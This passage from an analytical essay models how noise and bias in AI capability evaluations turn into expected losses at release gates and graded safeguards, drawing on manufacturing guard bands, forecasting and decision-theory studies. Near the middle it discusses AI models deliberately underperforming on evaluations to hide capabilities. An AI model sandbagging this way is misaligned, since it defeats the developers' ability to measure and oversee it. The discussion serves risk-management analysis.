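Now suppose weak elicitation makes scores 10 points too low on average, while σ remains 5. The proportional-cost formula uses the average of e², which is b² + σ² when the bias is b. The average loss becomes 0.02 × (100 + 25)/2 = 1.25 million dollars, five times the loss from noise alone. Under fixed cost, each point of average absolute error costs 0.02 × 50 = 1 million dollars. The average absolute error is now 10.1 points, so the average loss rises from 4 million to 10.1 million dollars.

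Nearly all of this loss comes from false releases. A model reaches the cut-off only if its true capability plus the noise exceeds 60, so the developer releases most models between 50 and 60. A false hold requires the noise to add more than 10 points, or two standard deviations, and even then it affects only models just below the threshold. False holds make up less than 0.5% of the loss under either cost, compared with 50% when there is no bias.

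Eliminating the noise would lower the two losses only to $1 million and $10 million. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru moved their system's switching point 20 to 40 percent from its correct place, the system similarly still missed matches near that point even with a perfect estimate of the share. These figures apply to a bias that the developer has overlooked, because a developer that knows the size of its bias can correct the scores or move the cut-off by the same amount.

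The error budget contained a bias of −8 points and noise of 7.9. Its average squared error is 64 + 63 = 127, almost the same as the 125 above, so the loss under proportional cost is also about the same. Under fixed cost, the loss is about 9.3 million dollars. Two evaluations with different mixtures of bias and noise can therefore lead to similar losses, although running more tasks would help one much more than the other.

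When a test is biased, noise can reduce the expected loss for a particular model. With a bias of −10 and no noise, a model at 55 always scores 45, and the developer always releases it, at a fixed cost of 50 million dollars. Noise with a σ of 5 sometimes lifts the score above 50, which lowers the chance of release to 84 percent and the expected loss to 42 million. Dominitz and Manski found the same effect in their calculations, where maximum regret was sometimes smaller with a limited sample than with an unlimited one. This is not a reason to prefer a noisy test, because in the running example noise also causes the developer to release some models above 60 that it would otherwise have held, and the average loss goes up.

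### How many models lie near the threshold

Both formulas contain the density f because most of the models the developer misjudges are near the threshold. When σ is 5, 98 percent of the mistakes caused by noise involve models within 10 points of the threshold. *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) proves a general result about how the loss depends on the number of cases near the threshold.

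They studied rules that sort cases into two groups. The rule estimates the probability that a case belongs to the first group and puts it there if the estimate is at least one half. A mistake costs more the farther the true probability lies from one half, so this is a proportional cost. Their margin condition limits the share of cases close to the threshold:

Share of cases within distance t of the threshold ≤ C₀tᵅ

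Here C₀ is a constant, and a higher exponent α means that fewer cases lie very close to the threshold. In the running example, the share of cases within t points of the threshold is t/25, so α is 1.

Audibert and Tsybakov showed that if large estimation errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most a constant times σ^(1+α). When α is 1, this bound is proportional to σ², as in the example. If nothing is known about how many cases lie near the threshold, α is 0 and the bound is only proportional to σ.

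The proof treats cases near the threshold and far from it separately. At most a fraction C₀σᵅ of cases lie within σ of the threshold, and a mistake about any of them causes a loss at most proportional to σ, so their total contribution is at most a constant times σ^(1+α). The proof then divides the remaining cases into bands, each reaching twice as far from the threshold as the one before. Mistakes in farther bands cause larger losses, but the chance of an error large enough to cause such a mistake falls much faster than the loss grows. The total loss across these bands is therefore also at most a constant times σ^(1+α).

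The effect is easy to see if the running example's models are spread differently between 25 and 75. The losses in this table are averages per model under proportional cost:

| Share of models within t points of the threshold | α | Loss at σ = 5 | Loss at σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(t/25): crowded near the threshold | ½ | $321,000 | $113,000 |
| t/25: spread evenly | 1 | $250,000 | $63,000 |
| (t/25)²: sparse near the threshold | 2 | $106,000 | $13,000 |
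| None within 10 points, the rest spread evenly | Unlimited | $33,000 | $13 |

Halving the noise cuts the loss to about a third when many models are near the threshold, cuts it to an eighth when few are, and nearly eliminates it when there is a wide gap around the threshold. If every mistake does the same harm, the loss scales as σᵅ instead of σ^(1+α), because mistakes near the threshold are no longer less harmful.

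Under proportional cost, a developer that doesn't know how its models' capabilities are distributed can still be sure that the loss from a decision is at most the cost per point times the size of the error. When a decision is wrong, the threshold lies between the true capability and the score, so the true capability is closer to the threshold than to the score. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for AI agents deciding whether to use a "skill", a set of written instructions for some kind of task.

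In the running example, the average error at a σ of 5 is 4 points, so the bound on the average loss is 4 million dollars. The actual average loss is 0.25 million dollars, a sixteenth of the bound. The bound is loose because it holds for any bias, any shape of noise and any spread of models. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a paper on statistical methods in economics, uses the same kind of bound for a finite list of cases when the margin condition fails. No such bound exists under fixed cost, where an error of a tenth of a point can cost the full 50 million dollars.

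### Coin tosses in factory approvals

Manufacturers have long used thresholds of this kind to approve suppliers and release products. Jiang and Yang (2026) study these rules in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. In this field, "process capability" means how reliably a process makes parts within their permitted limits. The usual index, C_pk, is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations of the measurements. Many manufacturers approve a process if its estimated C_pk is at least 1.33, often after measuring only 20 to 50 parts.

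Jiang and Yang show that the chance of approval follows the same Φ formula as the gate in the running example. As the number of measured parts grows, the chance of approving a process whose true C_pk is exactly 1.33 tends to one half, while the range of processes with an uncertain outcome narrows. With 32 measured parts, the C_pk estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the gate misjudges more than 30 percent of processes within 0.05 of the threshold.

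The study counts mistakes but doesn't estimate the loss from each one. This close to the threshold, a decision no better than chance leads to almost no loss if the loss from a mistake is proportional to the distance from the threshold, but to a large loss if every mistake carries the same fixed loss.

The study also includes data on 880 dimensions, such as the length or width of a part, with 32 measurements of each. Jiang and Yang repeatedly drew new samples from each set of measurements and recorded how often the decision changed. It practically never changed for at least half of the dimensions, but for 7.8 percent of them it changed in more than a fifth of the samples. Most decisions were safe, and the uncertainty was concentrated in a small group near the threshold, as expected from the loss curves.

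### Assumptions that may fail for AI

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced models usually express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds that trigger particular safeguards. Their gates are therefore similar to those in factories, but when a developer can strengthen a safeguard gradually, errors may have different effects than when the only choice is to release or hold the model. AI gates also differ from factory gates in ways that could make the formulas inaccurate.

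A factory may judge hundreds of dimensions, while an AI developer may judge only a few models a year. With four models a year and a σ of 5, the developer in the example would make no mistakes in about 72 percent of years. In each of the other years, it would lose at least 50 million dollars under fixed cost. The average loss is 16 million dollars a year, but no single year would have that loss, and the developer would need decades of releases to check the average against experience.

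With so few models, f is better understood as how plausible the developer finds each value near the threshold for the next model. Suppose the developer's forecast for a model is a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. At a σ of 5, the expected loss under fixed cost is then $7.4 million, compared with $4 million for the evenly spread models.

Models may also cluster near the threshold. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, reports on another 500 dimensions. Of these, 151 (30 percent) had an estimated C_pk within 0.10 of the threshold, compared with 4.5 percent in the first study. The density near the threshold was thus more than six times as high, so by the formulas above the same measurement error would cause more than six times as much loss. The first paper suggests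 that firms may tune their processes to just meet the requirement, to avoid paying for extra quality.

AI developers could have a similar incentive to keep a model just below a level that triggers expensive safeguards. Screening can also concentrate tested models near the threshold, since models far below any level of concern may never reach an in-depth test. If the example's models all lay between 45 and 55, the loss at a σ of 5 would be $16 million under fixed cost and $0.6 million under proportional cost.

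The loss from a mistake also may not grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. In the second manufacturing study, one dimension had a C_pk almost exactly at the threshold and an estimated 33 defects per million parts. Raising the estimated spread of its measurements by 13 percent, a typical error for a sample of 32, increased the estimate to 211 defects per million, and lowering the spread by 13 percent reduced it to 2.3. If harm from AI models grows this steeply with capability, assuming a constant loss per point understates the loss from releasing the most capable ones. If the loss from a mistake grew with the square of the distance, for instance, the average loss would grow with the cube of σ.

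The calculation that took one error at a time used only the average size of the errors and the average of their squares. It therefore works whether or not the errors follow a bell curve, provided that they do not depend on the model's true capability. Rare large errors still raise the average square a good deal. If one test in 20 goes badly wrong and lowers the score by 20 points on top of the usual noise, the loss rises from 4 million to 4.8 million dollars under fixed cost and from 0.25 million to about 0.44 million under proportional cost.

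Rare errors matter most for models far from the threshold, because ordinary noise almost never changes the release decision for them. With a σ of 5, a model at 70 has about a 0.003 percent chance of release and an expected loss of about 1,600 dollars under fixed cost. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the model deliberately scores below 50, the expected loss rises to about 1 million dollars. Deliberate underperformance also depends on true capability, since a model can hide only abilities it has, and this violates the condition the averages rely on.

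A developer can't estimate the chance of deliberate underperformance from repeated runs, because a model that hides its abilities may do so every time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure. The paper's example, a safety argument for a coding agent, therefore relies on controls that work whatever the agent's capability, such as physical safeguards and checks on the code it produces.

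## Whether graded choices respond to error in the same way

Most evaluation errors don't change the outcome of a release gate, because a score that is a few points off usually leads to the same decision as the correct score would. But when a developer makes a graded choice, such as adjusting the strength of its safeguards to the measured score, any error in the score makes the safeguards at least slightly too strong or too weak.

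To compare the two kinds of choice, suppose the developer in the running example releases every model but adjusts its safeguards. Safeguard strength uses the same scale as capability, so a model with a true capability of 55 needs safeguards of strength 55. The developer sets the strength equal to the score, and a mismatch costs 0.01 million dollars times the square of its size in points. If this model scores 59, its safeguards are 4 points too strong, and the developer loses 0.01 × 4² = 0.16 million dollars because they block harmless uses. If it scores 51, they are 4 points too weak, and the extra harm costs the same amount.

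The numbers are invented, but a squared loss is a reasonable first guess for a graded choice, because any smooth loss curve has roughly this shape near its lowest point. Slight changes from the best strength in either direction make little difference, because their effects on usefulness and safety roughly cancel out. Larger changes do disproportionately more damage.

The mismatch equals the evaluation error, so with a bias of b the average loss is

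Average loss for a graded choice = 0.01 × (b² + σ²)

Without bias, noise of 5 points costs 0.25 million dollars per model and noise of 10 points costs 1 million. These are the same average losses as the gate had under proportional cost. The amounts match because of the prices, since the gate's formula, cfσ²/2, also equals 0.01σ² million dollars when c is 1 million dollars and f is 0.02. But the prices don't explain why both losses grow with the square of the noise, even though most errors don't change a gate's decision and every error changes a graded choice.

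### A graded choice as many small gates

This is because a graded choice amounts to many yes-or-no choices at once. Suppose the safeguards consist of 50 separate measures, with thresholds one point apart from 25.5 to 74.5. The developer should switch on every measure whose threshold is below the model's true capability, but it has to decide based on the score. A mistake about one measure costs 20,000 dollars for each point between its threshold and the true capability, a fiftieth of the cost per point at the single gate.

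A model with a true capability of 55 and a score of 59 then gets four unnecessary measures, whose thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 points above its true capability. These distances add up to 8 points, so the loss is 0.16 million dollars, the same as under the squared rule.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proved a general result that includes this one. They studied ways of scoring forecasts, and showed that squared error is a sum of losses at gates whose thresholds lie evenly along the whole scale. The simple case takes one integral. Let x be the true capability and x + e the score, with a positive error e. A gate with threshold θ makes a mistake only if θ lies between x and x + e, and under proportional cost the loss from that mistake is proportional to |x − θ|. Adding up the losses over all these thresholds gives

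∫ |x − θ| dθ, taken from x to x + e, = e²/2

The integral is the area of a triangle whose base is the range of thresholds between the true capability x and the score. The base has length e, and the height rises from zero at x to e at the score. If the score is too low, the triangle lies on the other side of x and has the same area. Doubling the error doubles both the number of mistaken gates and the average loss at each, so the total loss quadruples.

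The graded choice compares one model with many thresholds, instead of many models with one threshold as the release gate in the running example does. The average loss is the same because the loss depends only on how far apart the model and the threshold are. Multiplying the triangle's area by the price c and the density f gives cfe²/2, which is the gate's average loss for an error of e.

Under fixed cost, every mistaken gate decision loses the same amount, so the triangle becomes a rectangle with an area proportional to |e|. Ehm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment and a bet. An investor who pays θ for an unknown future revenue and turns out to be wrong loses the difference between θ and the revenue. Someone who bets on whether the revenue will exceed θ wins or loses a fixed sum, however close the revenue is to θ.

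The loss from a graded choice can also be proportional to the error. If a mistake about any of the 50 measures cost a flat 1 million dollars, a 4-point error would cost 4 million and an 8-point error 8 million. Whether the loss grows in proportion to the error or to its square depends on how much a near miss costs, which the number of options does not determine.

### One model and the average of many

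For any particular model, the two kinds of choice can lead to very different losses. The table shows expected losses in millions of dollars when σ is 5 and there is no bias:

| True capability | Graded choice | Gate, proportional cost | Gate, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| 51 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 21.0 |
| 55 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 0.25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
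| **Average from 25 to 75** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **4.0** |

The graded choice has the same expected loss for every model. Under proportional cost, the gate does worse than the graded choice for the 37 percent of models that are between about half a point and 10 points from the threshold. It does better for the rest, and the differences average out to zero.

The gate's losses are also less predictable. Under proportional cost, the standard deviation of the loss on a randomly chosen model is about 1.1 million dollars for the gate and 0.35 million for the graded choice. With four releases a year, either choice would cost 1 million dollars a year on average, but the gate's losses would come in a few bad years, while the graded choice's losses would occur every year.

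With a fixed cost, even the average losses differ. At a σ of 5, the gate loses 16 times as much as the graded choice, but that ratio depends on the invented prices. The change in the ratio as the test improves is more informative. Cutting σ from 5 to 1 divides the graded loss by 25, to 10,000 dollars, but divides the gate's loss only by 5, to 0.8 million dollars, so the ratio rises from 16 to 80. To keep the average loss below 1 million dollars per model, the developer could tolerate a σ of 10 for the graded choice but only about 1.25 for the fixed-cost gate.

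The match under proportional cost also depends on the models being spread evenly around the threshold. The gate's average loss rises if more models lie near the threshold and falls if fewer do, but the graded choice would cost 0.25 million either way because it has no single threshold.

The two losses also stop matching when errors are very large. The gate's average loss levels off, while the squared loss keeps growing unless the safeguards have a weakest and a strongest setting.

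### Comparing tests across thresholds

Ehm and colleagues also turned their result into a chart, which they call a Murphy diagram. It plots a forecast's average loss at a gate against the gate's threshold. A forecast with the lower curve at every threshold is the better choice for any mixture of such gates. If the curves cross, the better forecast depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

Suppose the developer can buy one of two unbiased tests. Test A has a σ of 5 for all models. Test B has a σ of 3 for models below 50 and 6.4 for models above 50. Both have an average squared error of 25, so with a graded choice, errors from either test would cost 0.25 million dollars per model. The two tests' errors would also cost the same as each other at a gate with a threshold of 50 and a proportional cost. But at a threshold of 35, errors would cost 0.24 million with test A and only 0.10 million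 with test B, and at a threshold of 65, they would cost 0.24 million with test A and 0.36 million with test B. An overall accuracy figure is therefore enough to compare the tests only for a graded choice, and a developer with a single gate needs to know how accurate each test is near that gate's threshold.

Medical researchers have argued over the same issue. They often judge a predicted probability by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that this score is proportional to the average regret of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Critics had objected that no doctor would consider most of those thresholds. For a lymph node biopsy, for example, the relevant range might be a risk of 5 to 20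 percent.

Flores and colleagues accept the objection and derive versions of the score that average only over a plausible range of thresholds. They also show that log loss, another common measure, puts extra weight on extreme thresholds, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. For an AI developer, squared error is therefore a fair summary of a test only if the safeguards it informs come in steps across the whole range of capability. If they all start between 45 and 55, errors on models near 30 matter very little.

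### Staged access and middle options

Developers can make a deployment decision less all-or-nothing by releasing a model in stages or by adding an option between releasing it and holding it back. Suppose the developer in the example first decides whether to give trusted partners access and then whether to release the model to the public. The threshold is 55 for partners and 45 for the public, and a mistake at either stage costs a fixed 25 million dollars, half the original cost.

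The largest expected loss for any one model falls from 25 million dollars to about 13 million, because no model can be close to both thresholds. The average loss stays at 4 million dollars per model, since each of the two stages adds 0.8 × 0.02 × 5 × 25 = 2 million. It would also be 4 million with fifty stages and 1 million dollars at stake in each. Staging replaces one large jump with several small ones, but the average loss still grows in proportion to the error.

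The loss grows with the square of the error instead only if the loss from a mistake becomes small near each stage's own threshold. This is plausible where harm depends on the number of users, since giving access to slightly too many people does only slightly more harm. It is less plausible where one malicious partner could do all the damage, or where a legal penalty applies in full however small the mistake.

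A middle option with a fixed cost works differently. Suppose the developer can offer restricted access to any model at a cost of 10 million dollars in lost revenue and remaining risk. A mistaken full release or hold costs 50 million, so restricted access is better whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 20 percent. With a σ of 5, the chance is that high for scores within 4.2 points of 50, which about 17 percent of models get. Restricting access to those models reduces the average loss from 4 million dollars to 2.8 million.

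If the noise doubles, so does the range of scores for which the developer needs restricted access, and the average loss rises to 5.6 million dollars. Restricted access reduces the average loss by the same percentage at every level of noise, so it doesn't change how the loss responds to noise. It is worth using only if it costs less than 25 million dollars, since even a coin toss costs no more than that. Under proportional cost, the limit is about 2 million dollars, because mistakes close to the threshold cost little.

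Another middle option is to gather more evidence, and *Deployment-complete benchmarking* shows how much measurement this may require. The study's rule makes an immediate decision only when all similar past cases called for the same one, and otherwise requires measuring the property that matters. This cut wrong decisions from 20.3 percent to 0.128 percent in the materials data and from 1.19 percent to 0.027 percent in the toxicity data. But the rule decided only 2.46 percent of materials and 0.66 percent of compounds immediately and sent the rest for measurement, so the improvement came almost entirely from the measurements.

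The same paper suggests that loss may not fall to zero even when benchmark error does. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers gave a decision rule perfect benchmark results and varied how much the right decision depended on something the benchmark didn't measure. The results settled the decision for every candidate when nothing was missing, but for only 69.9 percent and then 45.4 percent of candidates as the unmeasured part grew. A developer could similarly remove all the noise and scoring faults from a test and still face a loss if the test leaves out part of the danger.

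### Battery trading

The loss curves discussed so far come from formulas, but some researchers have measured such curves experimentally. They take a decision problem whose correct inputs they know, add errors of a chosen size, and record how much worse the decisions become.

Battery trading is convenient to study because operators buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and years of prices are public. Falezza (2026), in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, ran 24,000 simulations of a battery on the German market with artificial price forecasts. He controlled how well each forecast ranked the periods of the day from cheapest to most expensive, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Revenue rose steeply until the correlation reached about 0.7, then levelled off above about 0.85, near what perfect foresight would earn.

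With real forecasts, revenue changed little when errors were small, as expected from the squared rule. One forecast had an average error 53 percent smaller than another's but earned 99.7 percent of the ideal revenue instead of 99.2 percent, a gain of less than 9 euros a day. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast earned 32.8 percent.

The paper's title overstates its results. Among the five forecasts that Falezza compared, including perfect foresight, the ones with smaller average errors always earned more. The point where the curve levels off also depends on how he generated the errors. His main method produced forecasts that varied less than real prices, so the simulated battery traded cautiously. With methods that kept the full variation, the curve leveled off at 0.95 to 0.99.

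Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in the single-author preprint *Price Information Is Not Enough*, found that a forecast can also be worse than none. The study used 939 days of French prices and added random noise at eleven levels. A battery operator with perfect foresight earned 61,100 euros per megawatt a year, and one who knew only the average price for each month and hour earned 47,500. An operator who relied on the noisy forecast earned less than the second amount once the typical error passed 10 to 20 euros per megawatt-hour, even though the averages were off by 39 euros. With a forecast error of 40 euros, that operator earned only about 31,000 euros.

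More careful rules blended the forecast with the monthly average and gave the forecast less weight as the noise increased. The best of them still earned only about 41,000 euros at that noise level. Losses under these rules peaked at a noise of 80 euros and then shrank, because the rules gave the forecast almost no weight at extreme noise.

Errors in the order of the prices were the cause. In another test, the operator had every price right except that the day's lowest and highest were swapped, and revenue fell 53 percent below the ideal. An operator that knew only the correct order still captured 90 percent of the possible gain over the monthly averages. Errors that persist from one hour to the next, as real forecast errors do, caused less damage than independent noise, but using a forecast with a typical error of 40 euros still earned less than using the averages.

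The break-even points don't carry over to AI releases, which have no daily cycle of buying and selling, but the comparison with ignoring the estimate still applies. In the running example, the developer could ignore all scores and give every model safeguards of strength 50, at an average cost of 2.1 million dollars per model. Matching the safeguards to the score costs more than that once σ exceeds about 14 points. A single gate is less exposed to this problem, because even with a useless test it costs no more on average than releasing every model.

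### Noise and one-sided errors under a hard limit

A study of medical treatment and equipment maintenance resembles a release gate more closely, because the decision must stay within a limit. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, simulated the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with 21 candidate strategies. The aim was to choose the strategy with the best survival among those whose total cost stayed within a budget. The simulator supplied each strategy's true survival and cost, so the researchers could distort these figures and measure how much worse the resulting choices were.

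They compared two rules. The simple rule accepted any strategy whose estimated average cost was within the budget. The cautious rule also considered how widely the cost might vary, and rejected a strategy if its estimated chance of exceeding the budget was above a limit, usually 20 percent. A violation meant choosing a strategy whose true average cost was over budget.

The cautious rule never violated the budget under random noise of up to 30 percent, but its survival was 14.3 percentage points below the best achievable without noise and 18.0 points below it with the most noise. The simple rule's violations fell from 12.8 to 6.8 percent as the noise increased, while its shortfall in survival rose from 0.5 to 3.9 points. Noise in the survival estimates steered it away from strategies close to the limit. A developer that counted only its false releases could be misled in the same way, because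 a noisier test may reduce one kind of mistake while making the decisions worse overall.

One-sided errors had a different effect. The researchers made all costs look too low, much as weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The cautious rule had no violations when costs were underestimated by 10 percent or less, and its violation rate was 0.7 percent at an underestimate of 30 percent. The rate then jumped to 9.2 percent at an underestimate of 40 percent and 33.1 percent at 50 percent. The simple rule's violation rate was between 28.9 and 88.7 percent across the same range.

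The cautious rule effectively had a safety margin. The margin absorbed all the noise that the researchers tried, but it absorbed bias only up to a point and then failed quickly. That point is specific to the simulation. When the researchers replaced the injected error with estimates from trained prediction models, the rule failed with one model even though that model's overall bias was within the apparently safe range. The study therefore supports the distinction between noise and bias at a gate, but it doesn't show how much bias a margin at an AI developer would withstand.

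Kim and Jang also distinguish two kinds of limit, which correspond to fixed and proportional cost. Exceeding a maintenance crew's budgeted hours is an administrative event that costs about the same whether the excess is one shift or three. When the limit is on cumulative exposure, such as a lifetime dose, the harm grows with the excess. They recommend limiting how often overruns happen in the first case and how large they are on average in the second.

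### When several errors occur together

The identity behind the 50 small gates assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses from separate mistakes. In *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, Smet (2025) tested when this holds. He simulated classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) at chosen levels of accuracy, fed their output into three planning problems, and measured the regret.

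In one problem, a machine had to process jobs in order of priority, and the classifier predicted each job's priority. In another, a planner had to fill a container of limited capacity with the most profitable items. The third was to find the fastest route across a city, using the classifier's predictions of how congested each road was. Better accuracy reduced regret in all three, but the size of the reduction and the shape of the curve relating regret to accuracy varied by problem. Regret also grew with the stakes. For example, confusing job priorities caused more regret when the priorities differed more.

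As a shortcut, Smet also estimated each curve by measuring the regret from one misclassification at a time and adding up the results. For the job schedule, the estimate was usually within 0.5 percent of the full simulation. For the route across the city, it was always too high, and with poor classifiers it was sometimes more than twice the true figure. Two misjudged roads may each be enough to send a driver on the same detour, so the sum can count that detour twice even though the driver takes it only once.

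Safeguards can interact in the same way. If either of two filters would stop a request, wrongly switching off one may do no harm, while switching off both lets the request through. Adding up the loss from each single mistake would miss the loss from switching off both, whereas in Smet's route problem the sum exaggerated the loss. A developer with overlapping safeguards would therefore need to simulate errors in combination before relying on the squared rule. The developer can do this with Smet's method before anyone builds the test, because the method needs only assumed error rates and a model of the decision.

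### Decisions about language models

AI developers often choose a dataset for a large model by training small models on the candidate datasets and picking the one whose small model scores best. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in *Signal and Noise*, using models trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, ranked the pair in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters.

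They defined a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores between models, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last stages of its training. Neither alone was a good predictor of how often the small models gave the right answer. The ratio of signal to noise was a much better predictor, explaining 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks. This fits the gate's formula, in which the chance of a wrong decision depends on the distance to the threshold divided by σ.

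Of the studies described here, this one is the closest to AI releases, but it measures how often developers would choose wrongly, not how serious the mistakes would be. Counting every wrong choice equally assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. That is probably too harsh for datasets, because the pairs that are hardest to rank tend to be those where the choice matters least. The study also concerns small models and the choice of training data, whereas a release decision compares one model with a level of danger, and nobody can check the answer by training a bigger model.

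None of these six studies measures a loss curve for real releases of frontier models. The researchers could calculate the loss because they had the correct answer from a simulator, past prices, further measurements or a larger training run. A developer deciding on a release has no such answer. The experiments can show which shapes of curve occur and what causes them, but choosing between a squared and a proportional loss for a particular AI release still requires a judgment about how much loss a slightly wrong decision would cause.

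Heineman and colleagues have published 900,000 evaluation results. Someone could use them to weight each wrong choice of dataset by how much worse the resulting 1-billion-parameter model performed, and plot the average against the noise. That would give a measured loss curve for a decision about language models, though the loss would be in benchmark points rather than in harm or money.

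## Choosing the cut-off and the safety margin

So far, both kinds of mistake in the running example have cost the same, and the developer has held every model that scored above 50. With dangerous capabilities, a false release is usually much worse than a false hold. In that case, the developer should also hold some models that score below the threshold, and it can calculate the right safety margin from the two costs and the noise in the test.

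### The cut-off with the lowest expected loss

After seeing a model's score, the developer puts the chance that its true capability is above the threshold at p. The expected loss from releasing the model is p times the cost of a false release. The expected loss from holding it is (1 − p) times the cost of a false hold. Holding is cheaper when

p > cost of a false hold / (cost of a false hold + cost of a false release)

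With equal costs, the right-hand side is one half, which is the chance that a model scoring 50 is above the threshold. If a false release costs 99 million dollars and a false hold costs 1 million, both fixed, the developer should hold any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being above the threshold.

The models in the example are spread evenly in capability, so the true capability of a model that scores s follows a bell curve centred on s with standard deviation σ. The chance that it exceeds 50 is therefore Φ((s − 50)/σ), which equals 1 percent when s is 2.33 standard deviations below 50. With a σ of 5, the safety margin is 11.6 points and the cut-off is 38.4.

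| Cut-off | False releases (share of all models) | False holds (share of all models) | Average loss per model ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 45 | 0.83% | 10.8% | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.08% | 20.1% | 0.28 |
| **38.4** | **0.03%** | **23.3%** | **0.27** |
| 35 | Below 0.01% | 30.0% | 0.30 |
| Hold every model | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The margin cuts the average loss by 93 percent, but the developer then holds 47 percent of the models it should release, compared with 8 percent without a margin. False holds account for most of the remaining loss.

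A safety margin that is too small costs more than one that is too large. Setting the cut-off 5 points too high raises the average loss to 0.56 million dollars, while setting it 5 points too low raises it to only 0.33 million. As the last row of the table shows, a developer that held every model without testing would lose 0.5 million dollars per model. The test therefore saves only 0.23 million per model, by identifying models that are clearly safe to release.

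Adding up both kinds of mistake over all models gives a formula for the loss at the best cut-off:

Average loss ≈ hfσ × (cost of a false hold + cost of a false release)

Here f is again the density of models, 0.02 per point, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the chosen margin. The height is 0.40 with no margin and 0.027 with a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, so this margin divides the loss by about 15 at any noise level. The margin and the remaining loss still grow in proportion to σ. Halving σ to 2.5 halves the margin to 5.8 points and the loss to 0.13 million dollars. At the 7.9 points of noise in the error budget, the margin would be 18.4 points, and the developer would hold back 70 percent of the models it should release.

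Under proportional cost, the same 99-to-1 ratio gives a smaller margin of 1.72σ, or 8.6 points, because releasing a model just above the threshold does little harm. The margin is again proportional to σ, and the remaining loss still grows with σ².

### Guard bands in industrial measurement

Inspectors who check products against a limit call the safety margin a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a joint guide from several international measurement bodies, describes "simple acceptance", where the cut-off equals the limit. A common alternative, and the default in one international standard, is a guard band of two standard deviations, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is faulty to at most 2.3 percent.

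By the cost rule, a limit of 2.3 percent makes sense if a false release costs about 43 times as much as a false hold. In the running example, a margin of two standard deviations would put the cut-off at 40, where the loss is only slightly above the minimum. The industrial default would therefore work well for this developer, but much less well for one with very different costs.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. Fining an innocent driver is the worse mistake, so the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has exceeded the limit of 100 km/h. They should therefore issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or higher. Similarly, at a product gate, where a high score favours release, a developer that fears shipping a poor system would set its cut-off above the threshold.

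The guide also shows what to do when σ itself is uncertain. A laboratory that screens animals for a banned steroid estimated its noise from only ten samples, so for 95 percent confidence it multiplied the noise by 1.83 instead of the usual 1.64. If the developer in the example had estimated its σ of 5 from ten repeated measurements, it would need a multiplier of 2.82 instead of 2.33, and the margin would grow from 11.6 to 14.1 points.

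Even a narrow guard band leads to many false rejections. In another of the guide's examples, 10 percent of a factory's resistors fall outside their permitted range, and the factory uses a guard band of half a standard deviation. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 84, of which one is faulty, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. In the running example, the developer should have released about a third of the models it holds back.

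Some manufacturers base the guard band on a limit on faulty items instead of on costs. In one of the guide's examples, a ball bearing maker allows at most 0.1 percent of its output to be faulty bearings that pass inspection, and calculates the guard band from that limit. An AI developer that can't put a price on its mistakes could do the same, but limiting only false releases wouldn't limit how many safe models it holds back. OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences.

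### Correcting a biased score

The guide assumes that whoever took the measurement has corrected every known bias. A margin that allows only for noise is a poor substitute for that correction. If scores in the example were 8 points too low and the developer didn't notice, a cut-off of 38.4 would leave a real margin of only 3.6 points, and the average loss would rise from $0.27 million to $1.44 million.

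For a single gate, adding 8 points to every score leads to the same decisions as lowering the cut-off by 8 points, to 30.4. Recalibrating the score is better when it informs several decisions, such as a release gate and a set of graded safeguards, particularly if the bias varies with capability level. The developer can then correct the score once instead of adjusting each cut-off, and can change a cut-off later without estimating the bias again.

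*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) analyses the limits of recalibration for programs that estimate the probability of an outcome. It divides the regret into two parts. One comes from miscalibration, meaning the stated probabilities don't match how often the outcome occurs. The other, called grouping loss, remains after recalibration because cases with the same score can have different true probabilities. The paper gives a formula for the first part and bounds for the second. Recalibration removes most of the regret when the first part is larger, but the program needs further training when the second is larger.

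For example, suppose weak elicitation lowers the scores of half the models by 12 points and the other half by 4. Adding the average of 8 points to every score leaves the first half 4 points too low and the second half 4 points too high. The best single cut-off for these adjusted scores is 35.7, and the average loss is $0.32 million. If the developer knows which models are in each half, it can correct each half separately, return to a cut-off of 38.4, and reduce the average loss to $0.27 million.

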